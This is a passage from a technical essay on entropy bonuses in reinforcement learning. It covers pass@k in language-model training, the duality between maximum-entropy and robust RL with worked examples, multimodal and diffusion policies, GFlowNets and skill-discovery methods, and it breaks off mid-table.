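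This may happen in practice. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* cites research finding that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at solutions its base model could already reach, and that it can reduce the number of problems solved in k attempts when k is large. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting pass@1 and pass@k together. It also claims that evolution strategies, which test random changes to a model's parameters, preserve a broader range of solutions than GRPO. If so, a designer could get more variety by changing the training algorithm instead of adding a bonus.

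A model judged by pass@k has to stay random after training. With greedy decoding, all k samples are the same, so pass@k equals pass@1. Entropy remains a means even then, because the user wants at least one correct answer among the samples.

Token-level entropy is a poor measure of this kind of variety. A model that always uses the same method but chooses between two synonyms at 20 places can produce about a million different texts, with a total entropy of 13.9 nats. If the method is wrong, they all fail. A model that chooses evenly between two methods and then writes each in a fixed way has a total entropy of only 0.69 nats, but it will probably try both methods within a few samples. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that most current exploration techniques vary the tokens without ensuring that the model tries different strategies.

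A fall in average entropy might mean that the model has stopped making errors, dropped redundant phrases or lost a useful method. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* therefore looks at the spread over distinct *successful* solutions. The paper calls a loss of successful methods "harmful collapse" only if the loss coincides with lower pass@k at large k or worse performance on unfamiliar problems.

Variety may also matter for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated. This is a correlation, and adding randomness wouldn't necessarily improve calibration.

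When pass@k is the aim, it also determines how much randomness is best. Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem, the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. With one sample, the model should always use the first method, for an 80% chance of success. With two independent samples, it should choose the first method 80% of the time, for an 84% chance. With three, it should choose the first method two thirds of the time, for a 91% chance. As in the retry problem, a model that can remember its failed attempts doesn't need the randomness.

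## Robustness to changed rewards and dynamics

Like a language model judged by pass@k, a robot may need to stay random after training if its rewards or its dynamics (how the world responds to its actions) can change. Robust reinforcement learning looks for a policy that gets a good return under the worst change in a given set, called the robust set. We can imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks that change. Every MaxEnt agent already plays against an adversary of this kind, though an unusual one.

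### The adversary behind the entropy bonus

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. It trained on rewards r(a), and an adversary replaces them with r̃(a). Let Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) be the cut to each reward, which is negative if the adversary raises that reward. The adversary has a budget B and must satisfy

α log Σₐ exp( Δ(a)/α ) ≤ B

Cutting an action's reward uses an amount of the adversary's budget that grows exponentially with the size of the cut, but the adversary can free up budget by raising another action's reward.

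The identity that Schulman and colleagues used to derive the exponential policy holds for any set of numbers, so the cuts can take the place of the Q-values:

E[Δ] + α H(π) = α log Σₐ exp( Δ(a)/α ) − α KL

Here KL is the divergence of π from the policy proportional to exp(Δ/α). It is never negative, and the log-sum-exp is at most B, so the average cut is at most B − αH(π). The return under the new rewards therefore satisfies

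E[r̃] ≥ E[r] + α H(π) − B

The right side is the MaxEnt objective minus a constant. The adversary can push the return all the way down to it by spending the whole budget and choosing cuts that make KL zero:

r̃(a) = r(a) − α log π(a) − B

The worst-case return equals the MaxEnt objective up to a constant, so the same policy maximizes both. This relation is a form of convex duality. Since −log π(a) is large for rare actions, the adversary adds reward to actions the agent seldom takes and removes reward from actions the agent takes often.

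*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a result of this form, at α = 1, for tasks with many steps. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that includes both the temperature and the budget. In these results, the budget limits an average over the states the agent visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

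If episodes vary in length, subtracting B at every step favours shorter ones, so the policy with the best guarantee may differ from the one that plain MaxEnt training finds.

### The choice between 2 and 1

The adversary can leave the rewards unchanged, with every cut at zero, only if its budget is at least α log n for n actions. With two actions, rewards of 2 and 1, and α = 1, the robust set therefore includes the original rewards only if the budget is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The table shows what the adversary does to four policies with a budget of log 2.

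| Probability of the action worth 2 | Return on the original rewards | Adversary's reward for that action | Adversary's reward for the other | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.31 | Unlimited | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.41 | 2.61 | 1.53 |
| 0.731 (MaxEnt) | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can cut that action's reward by nearly the full 0.693. It offsets the cut by raising the other action's reward enormously, which doesn't help the agent because it never takes that action. If the agent chooses by a fair coin toss, the adversary can't do better than leaving the rewards unchanged.

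The MaxEnt policy has the best guarantee, and its adversary makes both actions worth the same amount, 1.62. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call this an indifference condition. They show that it also holds in every state of a longer task if the policy is optimal and an action's worth includes future value as well as reward. The same indifference is familiar from games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player has no reason to prefer any move against an opponent who picks all three with equal probability.

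If the rewards were fixed at 1.62 for both actions, always taking the same action would also earn 1.62. The agent needs to randomize only because the adversary chooses the rewards after seeing the policy and would exploit any change in it.

The temperature determines how much the adversary can change the rewards. The next table again uses the smallest budget that includes the original rewards.

| Temperature α | Limit on the cut to one reward | Guarantee for the MaxEnt policy | Guarantee for always taking the better action |
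|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.93 | 1.51 | −4.93 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

At α = 0.1, the adversary is so weak that randomizing has almost no benefit. In this example, lowering the temperature until the loss of return is negligible also removes nearly all the protection.

### What the adversary is not allowed to do

This robust set leaves out some changes that an engineer would think of first. With α = 1 and a budget of log 2, the adversary can't cut the better reward by 0.1 without raising the other by at least 0.11, and it can't cut both rewards by 0.1. Increasing the budget by 0.1 would let it cut either the better reward alone or both rewards by 0.1, but would also lower every policy's guarantee by 0.1, so it would give no further reason to randomize.

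Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between robustness and guaranteed value in a gridworld where the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square just left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right to the pill and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. A higher temperature makes the policy robust to a stronger adversary but lowers the value the policy guarantees.

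They also criticize how Eysenbach and Levine set up the problem. The 2021 analysis includes a version of the constraint with a budget of zero, which requires the exponentials of the two cuts to sum to 1 or less. This is possible only if both cuts are negative, so the adversary has to *raise* both rewards. In the example, the policy is guaranteed 2.31, more than either action was originally worth. A higher temperature seems to make the policy less robust in this version, because the adversary has to raise the rewards further. Eysenbach and Levine themselves call that result somewhat surprising.

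Brekelmans and colleagues penalize the policy's KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding its entropy. The best policy for a single choice stays the same, but the robust set now includes the original rewards and grows with the temperature. I think their version is the one to use, because a claim of robustness should at least cover the case in which nothing changes.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove that the same duality holds not only for entropy but for any concave objective over the states and actions an agent visits, including those used in several methods for imitating an expert. They find it "somewhat unsettling" that regularization departs from the usual goal of maximizing expected reward, which has a basis in utility theory. They answer that the regularized policy still maximizes expected reward, for the reward the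 adversary picks.

This would be a neat way to remove entropy from the goal, but it proves less than it seems to. For entropy regularization, the adversary's reward is

r*(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

With this reward, whatever the agent gains now by taking one action instead of another, it loses in the value of the next state, so every policy earns the same return. A step in the paper's proof confirms this. The MaxEnt policy is optimal for r*, but so is a policy that always takes the same action. The reason to randomize comes from the game with the adversary, not from r* alone.

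### Changed dynamics

Changed dynamics are harder to handle. If every reward is multiplied by ten, a given change in dynamics can reduce the return by ten times as much, but the policy's entropy stays the same. An entropy bonus with a fixed temperature therefore can't match the loss at both reward scales. Ashlag and colleagues prove more generally that no penalty or bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly equal the effect of the worst change in dynamics. This rules out an exact match from entropy over actions, entropy over visited states or any mixture of the two.

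Eysenbach and Levine get a lower bound instead, by training the agent on a different reward. Rewards must be positive, and an episode has T steps with no discounting. In place of r, the agent receives the "pessimistic" reward

r̄(s, a, s′) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

The logarithm makes the agent cautious, since a drop in reward from 10 to 1 now counts as much as a drop from 100 to 10. It also turns multiplying the rewards by a constant into adding a constant, which removes the problem of scale. The second term, the entropy of the next state, draws the agent towards situations where the outcome is already random, which an adversary should find harder to exploit.

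The adversary replaces the dynamics p with p̃. At each step, the change uses up

log Σ p(s′|s, a) / p̃(s′|s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions and next states. Making a likely transition rare uses a lot. The expected total over the episode, under the original policy and dynamics, must not exceed a budget ε.

The proof rewrites the return under p̃ as a weighted average over the original dynamics. Taking logarithms turns the weights into something that looks like a cut to the reward, and the duality for rewards then applies to the action and the next state together. These steps give

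worst-case return ≥ T exp( J(π; p, r̄) − ε )

where J is the MaxEnt objective at α = 1, computed with the original dynamics and the pessimistic reward. So training a MaxEnt agent on r̄ raises a lower limit on what it can earn when the dynamics change.

The published theorem omits the −ε, and without it the bound can fail. Take a one-step task with two actions, both worth 1, and a certain next state. An agent that chooses by coin toss has a return of 1 and an entropy of 0.69, whatever happens to the dynamics. Their sum is 1.69, but the published bound requires at least exp(log 2), which is 2. Any budget ε that allows the original dynamics is at least log 2 here, so subtracting it in the exponent lowers the bound to at most 1, which is correct.

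The missing term also affects how to interpret their result about the size of the budget. They prove that ε is at least the policy's entropy summed over the episode, and conclude that a higher temperature makes the robust set larger. On this reading, the entropy target in SAC sets a minimum size for the set. But if the budget grows with the policy's entropy, subtracting the budget cancels what the entropy added to the guarantee. Entropy improves the guarantee only if one holds the budget fixed and compares policies against the same adversary.

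Even then the guarantee can be very weak. Suppose a task has 100 steps, deterministic dynamics, two actions and a reward of 1 at every step. A policy that takes one action 73.1% of the time falls short of the maximum entropy by 0.111 nats per step, or 11.1 nats in total. With the smallest budget that allows the original dynamics, the guaranteed return is therefore about 0.0015, even though no change to the dynamics could bring the actual return below 100.

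Eysenbach and Levine are open about several other limits:

- MaxEnt training doesn't make a policy robust for the reward it trains on. A designer who wants robustness for r has to train on r̄.
- Computing r̄ requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless they are equally random everywhere.
- The robust set differs from the ones that earlier work on robust control uses, and MaxEnt policies may not be robust to those.
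- Robustness appears only at relatively large temperatures.

In one of their worked examples, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus random noise. The adversary may shift the next state, and the largest possible shift grows with the square root of the amount by which its budget exceeds a fixed minimum. But they find that it must also make the dynamics noisier, because keeping the original variance would require an infinite budget. The set of allowed dynamics is therefore unusual in that it excludes a motor that pulls steadily to one side without adding noise.

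### Heavier robots, new obstacles and a moved hole

The experiments in the 2021 paper mostly support a looser claim, that policies trained with entropy perform better when something changes. Eysenbach and Levine describe standard tasks and don't mention switching to the pessimistic reward, so the results are evidence about ordinary MaxEnt training more than about the theorem.

The first experiment changed the masses of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d after training. It compared SAC with two methods built for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train the agent against an opponent that interferes with its actions or the dynamics. With a large temperature, SAC did at least as well as both over five runs. Because PR-MDP and NR-MDP were built on an older algorithm than SAC, they were also tested with larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. These changes made no significant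 difference overall, although PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method on Hopper when the robot was much heavier.

In another task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and obstacles appeared only at test time. An agent trained with a temperature of 0.01 had learned many routes and often got around the obstacles. An agent trained with the same code at 0.00001 always used one route and almost always hit them. The agents differed only in temperature, so this is good evidence that entropy made the difference. The agent with entropy also did better in a similar comparison, in which the robot had to press a button that was nearer or further away than in training.

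In a two-dimensional navigation task, MaxEnt training worked better than adding constant noise to an ordinary policy, because the MaxEnt agent randomizes less where mistakes bring large penalties. The agent had to pass some heavily penalized regions before reaching open ground, where the researchers later placed an L-shaped obstacle. The MaxEnt agent moved precisely past the penalized regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around the obstacle. The ordinary policy with added noise sometimes got around it too, but the noise also sent the agent into the penalized regions.

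They also moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode. Agents at every temperature did well when the puck was not moved, but only the agent with the highest temperature coped with large disturbances.

The experiment that came closest to testing a worst case used a robot arm that had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the most harmful direction to move the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time for small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the MaxEnt agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. Eysenbach and Levine attribute this success to the many routes the MaxEnt agent used. But an episode could last 200 steps, so random movement may also have let the peg find the hole by trial and error. If so, the robot was using randomness much as the forgetful agent with a hidden task does.

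Randomizing over routes improves the worst case without necessarily improving the average. Suppose a robot has two equally good routes, and an obstacle it can't see blocks one of them. A robot that always goes left succeeds every time or never, depending on where the obstacle is. One that tosses a coin succeeds half the time in either case. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, both robots average 50%. An experimenter who blocks the deterministic robot's route will see a large advantage for randomness, but this is a fair test only of the worst case.

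Ashlag and colleagues argue that action entropy gives little protection against blocked routes, because it usually adds noise around one dominant route, while entropy over visited states spreads the agent across several. The formulas for the worst-case reward reflect this difference. The adversary's change to the reward in a state depends only on how the agent acts there under action entropy, but on how often the agent visits the state under state entropy. State entropy therefore protects the agent against an adversary who knows its overall pattern of movement.

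Their own test was also a manipulation task with an obstacle on the best route. The agent with state entropy often got past the obstacle, and they present the agent with action entropy as an example of failure. In the 2021 result, however, action entropy was enough. Differences in obstacle size or temperature could explain the disagreement. State entropy did no harm under smaller, more uniform changes, but its advantage shrank when the agent had few practice runs for estimating which states it visits. Adding action entropy weakens their theoretical bound for changed dynamics, but they report that it often helped in practice.

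They also show that entropy regularization can be arbitrarily harmful if the designer cares about the worst episodes in an unchanged environment. Protection against changes in the environment doesn't necessarily protect against bad luck, or vice versa.

### Altered rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness to changed rewards on four simulated control tasks by scoring agents under the worst reward from their theorem, r − log π. SAC did well, while an ordinary policy-gradient method and a method that trained against adversarial rewards did not. The test is close to circular because it measures return plus entropy, which is what SAC maximizes.

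Husain and colleagues ran a more informative test. They trained SAC on an altered reward and measured its return on the true one. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole upright, the alteration added about 5 to any reward of −5 or lower, which made bad positions look much better than they were. In HalfCheetah, it added about 3 to any reward of zero or lower. They averaged the results over 1,000 episodes.

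In both tasks, some entropy gave a higher true return than none. Too much entropy reduced the return, as it did at an entropy weight of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah. A designer who suspects a mistake in the reward could take this as a reason to use a moderate entropy weight.

This is a weak test of the duality theorem, however. The true rewards are lower than the training rewards in some places and no higher anywhere else. As with cutting one reward by 0.1 and leaving the other alone, the adversary needs a larger budget to do this, and a larger budget lowers every policy's guarantee equally. So the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps better exploration during training.

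### Robustness that may not need randomness

The guarantee for changed rewards applies to the randomized policy. If a designer trains the agent on rewards of 2 and 1 at α = 1, then makes it always take its most probable action, the guarantee drops from 1.62 to 1.31. The pushing robot would likewise go back to a single route. By the removal test, entropy is therefore a standing means here.

Training with entropy can also make a policy robust in ways that may last after its randomness is removed. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies tasks with constraints, such as states that the agent must never enter. Fewer actions are safe near a forbidden region, so an agent that values future entropy tends to keep its distance. The most likely path is "repelled" by the constraints, and experiments confirm that the policy's most probable action is robust to noise in the actions. A designer could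 therefore train with entropy, then remove the randomness and keep the safety margin. The paper uses the temperature to control the size of that margin.

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained ten PPO agents at each of five levels of entropy to control chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. They then measured the proportional drop in each agent's performance when its observations were noisy. Training with entropy was associated with a smaller drop.

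They link this to flat solutions, where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect its behaviour. They measure flatness in the part of the network that computes the mean action. If flatness is the cause, much of the benefit might remain with the sampling noise switched off. Entropy would then have been a temporary means, as in Ahmed and colleagues' finding that it smooths the objective.

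### Starting from the uncertainty

Nobody in this literature seems to have chosen the entropy bonus because its robust set described what they were unsure about. Eysenbach and Levine say they set out to analyse an existing method instead of designing a new one, and in their reward experiments they took the temperature from earlier work on SAC. Brekelmans and colleagues also describe starting with the regularizer and deriving the robustness from it.

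*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts instead with the set of changes a designer is worried about and derives the regularizer that protects against them. The regularizer depends on the policy when rewards are uncertain, and must also depend on the value function when dynamics are uncertain, because the harm from an unexpected transition depends on the value of the state it leads to. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a longer treatment, shows that the regularized value then equals the worst-case value exactly. This equivalence is useful because solving a robust problem directly takes much more computation than solving a regularized one.

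Working in this order shows how much depends on the set. These are the best policies for the choice between 2 and 1 under three different worries:

| How the rewards might change | What the designer subtracts from expected reward | Best probability of the action worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each can fall by up to 0.5, independently | 0.5, whatever the policy | 1 |
| Together they can move a straight-line distance of up to 2 | 2 × the square root of the sum of squared probabilities | 0.689 |
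| The average of exp(Δ) over the two actions is at most 1 | KL divergence from a uniform policy | 0.731 |

With independent limits, the worst case for every policy is that each reward falls to its lowest value, so the agent gains nothing by randomizing. The MaxEnt policy would guarantee only 1.23, while always taking the better action would guarantee 1.5. Randomizing helps only when the adversary has to choose which action to attack, and even then entropy is not necessarily the best penalty.

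A designer with a definite list of possible rewards can still use MaxEnt training. Eysenbach and Levine propose searching for a substitute reward whose robust set covers the whole list, then training a MaxEnt agent on it. On ten problems with five actions and five possible reward functions each, this reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average. Choosing uniformly at random reached 60%, and optimizing against the lowest listed reward for each action reached 56%. The method requires solving an extra optimization problem, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes entropy attractive.

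When the uncertainty concerns the physical world, a designer can also expose the agent to it during training. Adversarial training, as in PR-MDP and NR-MDP, needs a second player and more settings to tune, and the results with changed masses don't show that it is generally worth the extra work. Domain randomization varies the environment during training, for example by drawing a new mass or obstacle position for every episode, and maximizes the average return. Eysenbach and Levine distinguish this from worst-case robustness but didn't include it in their comparisons.

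Training an agent on the changes in advance has an obvious advantage when the agent can observe what has changed. If the robot with two routes can see the obstacle and has practised with obstacles on both sides, it can learn to take the open route every time. A MaxEnt robot that has never met an obstacle chooses a route at random and may take the blocked one. An entropy bonus is still useful because the designer doesn't have to think of obstacles beforehand. That is a fair reason to use it against changes that nobody has listed, though the theorems give no guarantee for most of them.

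The conflict test has the same result as the removal test. In the choice between 2 and 1, the MaxEnt policy gives up 0.27 of expected reward if nothing changes, but its guarantee rises from 1.31 to 1.62. A designer could reasonably accept that trade, much as people buy insurance. If the designer then learned that the rewards were 2 and 1 and would stay fixed, robustness would no longer be a reason to give up the 0.27.

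## Multimodal policies and starting points for fine-tuning

A robot that knows several routes copes better with obstacles and may need less practice to learn a new task. Adding entropy to the reward is a common way to train such a robot. How well this works depends on how close the routes are in value and on what kinds of action distribution the policy can represent.

### Four goals of equal value

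Maximizing return gives an agent no reason to keep several equally good solutions, and small errors in its estimates can push it towards one of them. An entropy bonus with weight α favours choosing each solution equally often. With four equal solutions, an even split scores α log 4, or about 1.39α, more than committing to one, without losing any return.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a point that starts at the centre of four goals and moves on a plane for 20 steps. The reward peaks at each goal. Over repeated runs, the soft Q-learning policy reached all four goals, while the DDPG policy settled on one at random. Between goals, the soft Q-learning policy's actions formed separate clusters, but in some other places the Q-values had a single peak.

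The DDPG policy was no worse at the task, because any one of the goals is an optimal choice. The experiment shows, as Haarnoja and colleagues intended, that soft Q-learning can find and represent several solutions, but it doesn't show that an agent gains anything by keeping them.

### Ties and near-ties

Exact ties are rare outside examples that someone has built to contain them. Suppose one goal is worth 1.0, a second is worth slightly less, and α = 0.1. The exponential rule then gives these results:

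| Value of the second goal | Probability of choosing it | Average return lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.475 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

When the second goal is worth 0.9, the agent goes there 27% of the time. This lowers its expected return by 0.027, but its 0.58 nats of entropy add 0.058 to its objective. A much worse goal also causes little loss, because the agent rarely chooses it. With two options, the loss never exceeds about 0.28α.

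The loss in reward can grow with the number of options. If ten goals are each worth 0.9 and one is worth 1.0, the agent chooses the best goal only 21% of the time and loses 0.079 on average.

A designer may want a policy that varies among nearly equal goals but avoids poor ones. The temperature can't control these separately. Raising it to 0.5 makes a goal worth 0.9 about 82% as likely as the best goal, which is worth 1, but it also makes a goal worth 0.5 about 37% as likely as the best.

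### Policies that can hold several modes

The MaxEnt-optimal policy can have several peaks, or modes, but the agent can only learn a policy that its network can represent. SAC usually uses a Gaussian policy, which has one peak whatever the objective.

Suppose two equally good actions lie at −1 and 1, and any action more than 0.3 away from both fails. Actions drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 fail about 71% of the time. Actions drawn from a narrow curve centred on either good action almost always succeed, and that curve has only log 2 (0.69) nats less entropy than an even mixture of two such curves, one on each action. Unless the temperature is high, training will therefore favour committing to one action, much as DDPG does. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policy* (2025) attributes limits on the performance of MaxEnt algorithms to the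 bell-curve approximation.

This limit applies to each state separately. Over a whole run, an agent with a bell-curve policy can still reach different goals if its early random moves take it to places where different directions are best. That may be how some agents in the robustness experiments learned several routes.

Soft Q-learning avoids the limit with a network that turns random numbers into actions. During training, the algorithm draws a batch of actions for the same state, moves them towards higher Q-values, and pushes them apart with a strength proportional to α. Without the push, the network would learn to output a single high-value action, as DDPG's does.

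Celik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIME*, note that this technique is hard to scale to control problems with many dimensions. They instead use a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps. Diffusion policies can represent complicated distributions, but their entropy is hard to calculate because the probability of an action depends on every sequence of steps that could have produced it, and there are far too many to add up.

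DIME gets around this by comparing the steps that remove noise with a reverse process that adds it. The comparison gives a number that can't exceed the true entropy, so the algorithm can maximize a lower bound on return plus entropy. DIME beat other diffusion methods on all 13 difficult control tasks and the best bell-curve methods on 10 of them.

*Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) also reports better results than a bell-curve policy on standard simulated robots, with a temperature chosen separately for each task. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) get competitive performance with much less computation because they avoid tracing gradients back through every diffusion step.

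It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from entropy. The method in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* did only about as well as other diffusion algorithms, and Celik and colleagues say that most of those explore by adding noise to actions instead of maximizing entropy. The flexible policy may therefore matter more than the entropy bonus. High scores also don't show how many solutions a policy has kept, particularly if most benchmark tasks have one best action in each state, as Chan and colleagues suspect.

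### When varied outputs are the product

Keeping several solutions usually helps increase return, as it did for the swimming snake and the pushing robot. But some designers want the end product to be a varied set of outputs. For example, a chemist looking for a drug may want a long list of different molecules to test, with the more promising ones appearing more often.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, are designed for problems of this kind. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule, one piece at a time and aims to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to its reward R(x). Building an object is like water flowing through a network of pipes. Each finished object must receive an amount of water equal to its reward, and the flow into each partly built object must equal the flow out. The policy chooses each next piece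 with probability proportional to the flow through the corresponding pipe.

A MaxEnt agent seems to do the same thing, since it weights each trajectory by exp(return/α). But a trajectory is a way of building a molecule, and the same molecule may be possible to build in several ways. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, illustrate the problem with three molecules. There are two ways to build the middle one, because its two fragments can go on in either order, and one way to build each of the others. If all three have the same reward, the results are:

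| Method | Molecule A (one route) | Molecule B (two routes) | Molecule C (one route) | Entropy over routes (nats) | Entropy over molecules (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| GFlowNet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.10 |

The MaxEnt policy has more entropy in its actions but produces a less varied set of molecules. The bias can be enormous for larger objects. If ten different pieces can be added in any order, about 3.6 million routes lead to the same result.

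Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, show how to remove the bias by changing the reward. One first chooses a backward policy, P_B(s|s′), which gives the probability that a partly built object s′ came from each of its possible predecessors s. The rewards are then

r(s, s′) = log P_B(s|s′) for each building step

r(x) = log R(x) for finishing with object x

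In the example, molecule B has two possible predecessors. If the backward policy gives each a probability of one half, the last step to B has a reward of −log 2. This halves the weight of each route to B, so the two routes together count as much as the single route to A or C.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that with these rewards and a temperature of 1, the MaxEnt-optimal policy is exactly the GFlowNet policy, and the soft value of a state is the logarithm of the flow through it. Deleu and colleagues extend the result to tasks that also give rewards along the way. The task largely determines the temperature, as in the retry problem. If a designer sets α to 2 without doubling the building-step rewards, the bias returns. Doubling those rewards removes the bias, but the policy then produces molecules in proportion to the square root of R(x).

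This explains why MaxEnt methods did badly in earlier comparisons. According to Tiapkin and colleagues, those experiments used temperatures other than 1 and gave no rewards for the building steps. With the corrected rewards, they trained a variant of soft Q-learning to generate molecules that might bind to a particular protein. It found more distinct high-scoring molecules than three established GFlowNet methods. It also matched the target distribution better than two of them and about as well as the third.

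The aim in these tasks is a particular distribution over finished objects. Rewarding action entropy only approximates that distribution, and the corrected reward cancels the part of the entropy that comes from having several routes to the same object. Even the variety of molecules may be a means for the chemist, who wants many candidates because the predicted scores are unreliable and most candidates will fail. The case for treating the distribution as an end is stronger in statistics, where the objects might be possible explanations of some data and the statistician wants the distribution itself.

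### A robot that can run in any direction

Haarnoja and colleagues also tested whether a policy with many solutions is a good starting point for a new task. They first trained their four-legged robot in an empty area, with a reward equal to its speed in any direction. The robot trained with soft Q-learning at α = 0.1 set off quickly in a random direction, while the one trained with DDPG always ran the same way.

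The pretrained soft Q-learning policy was then fine-tuned in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped one. In the straight hallways, the reward was still speed, but walls blocked sideways movement. In the U-shaped hallway, the robot had to follow a curved path to a target. Over 10 runs, the pretrained soft Q-learning policy learned faster than a DDPG policy that started from scratch. Starting from the pretrained DDPG policy worked poorly.

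Suppose a hallway allows only one of eight directions. A robot that picks a direction at random on each attempt succeeds one time in eight. A robot that always runs in one arbitrary direction has the same success rate, averaged over many training runs. The random robot's advantage is that it will soon have some successful attempts to learn from in every training run, while the other robot will start by running repeatedly into a wall in seven out of eight runs.

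As in the swimmer and maze experiments, comparing soft Q-learning with DDPG doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term. The comparison with DDPG trained from scratch also doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of already being able to walk. Haarnoja and colleagues had pretrained soft Q-learning policies at several temperatures, and fine-tuning each of them in the same hallways would have separated these benefits better.

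The pretraining reward was also unusually favourable, because it was the same for every direction. If only running north had been rewarded, a MaxEnt policy would have mostly run north, with some variation in its gait. A designer who expects future tasks to need other directions therefore has to choose a broad enough reward as well as an entropy bonus.

During fine-tuning, Haarnoja and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.001 within the first 20 of 200 training rounds. Over the same period they reduced the policy network's random inputs to a single fixed input, which made the policy deterministic. They explain that fine-tuning should recover a nearly deterministic policy. Entropy was thus a temporary means, useful at the start of the new task but undesirable by the end.

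### Skills chosen in advance

An agent can also keep several solutions without choosing among them at random at every step. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train a single network to perform many different skills. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a skill number z and gives it to the policy, which follows that skill until the episode ends. There is no task reward. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the state s, and the agent receives

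r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With six equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the discriminator does no better than chance and log 6, or 1.79, if it is certain and right.

This reward depends on the states the agent reaches, so varying actions that have no effect on the state earns nothing. The method, DIAYN, still uses SAC with α = 0.1 to make each skill act randomly. To remain recognizable while acting randomly, a skill has to stay well away from the states other skills visit, so the entropy helps spread the skills out. In simulation, the skills included running forwards and backwards, hopping and doing flips.

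Eysenbach and colleagues fine-tuned for each new task by taking the pretrained skill that earned the most reward on it and training that skill further. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, this was faster than starting with a random network, averaged over five runs. The comparison left out the pretraining steps, on the assumption that pretraining without a task reward uses negligible resources or that many later tasks will share it. A designer with a single task and a slow simulator might not save any time.

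DIAYN doesn't require its skills to be good at any task. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) adds that requirement in a method called SMERL. The agent always receives the task reward, but it receives the reward for being recognizable only when a skill's return is within ε of the best known return. With ε = 0.1, goals worth 1.0 and 0.9 both qualify, but a goal worth 0.5 does not. SMERL handles near-ties more directly than a temperature does, but the designer must first train an ordinary SAC agent to estimate the best return.

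If the environment changes, the SMERL agent tries each skill for one episode and keeps the one that works best. Suppose it has learned five routes and an obstacle blocks four of them. It will find the open route within five episodes and can then use it every time. A MaxEnt agent that picks evenly among the routes would succeed only one time in five until someone retrained it. Kumar and colleagues report that SMERL outperformed standard and robust methods when they added obstacles, pushed on a robot's joints or disabled some of its motors.

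SMERL keeps the benefit of having several solutions but doesn't need to choose among them at random once it has found one that works. It still uses SAC, so each skill remains somewhat random during training. For this use, the designer mainly needs a set of distinct skills and a record of which ones have failed.

### Whether a language model's entropy predicts later gains

Developers of language models face a similar choice of starting point. Before reinforcement learning, they usually train the model to imitate worked examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this stage and then choose one to train further. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that a high score at this stage doesn't reliably predict gains from reinforcement learning. If variety makes a good starting point, a checkpoint's entropy might predict those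 gains better than its score.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this on two coding models. They measured entropy at the start of each response, then trained with GRPO, doing three runs from each checkpoint. The table gives the averages for some of the checkpoints. An epoch is one pass through the worked examples.

| Model | Epochs of supervised training | Entropy (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
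|---|---|---|---|---|
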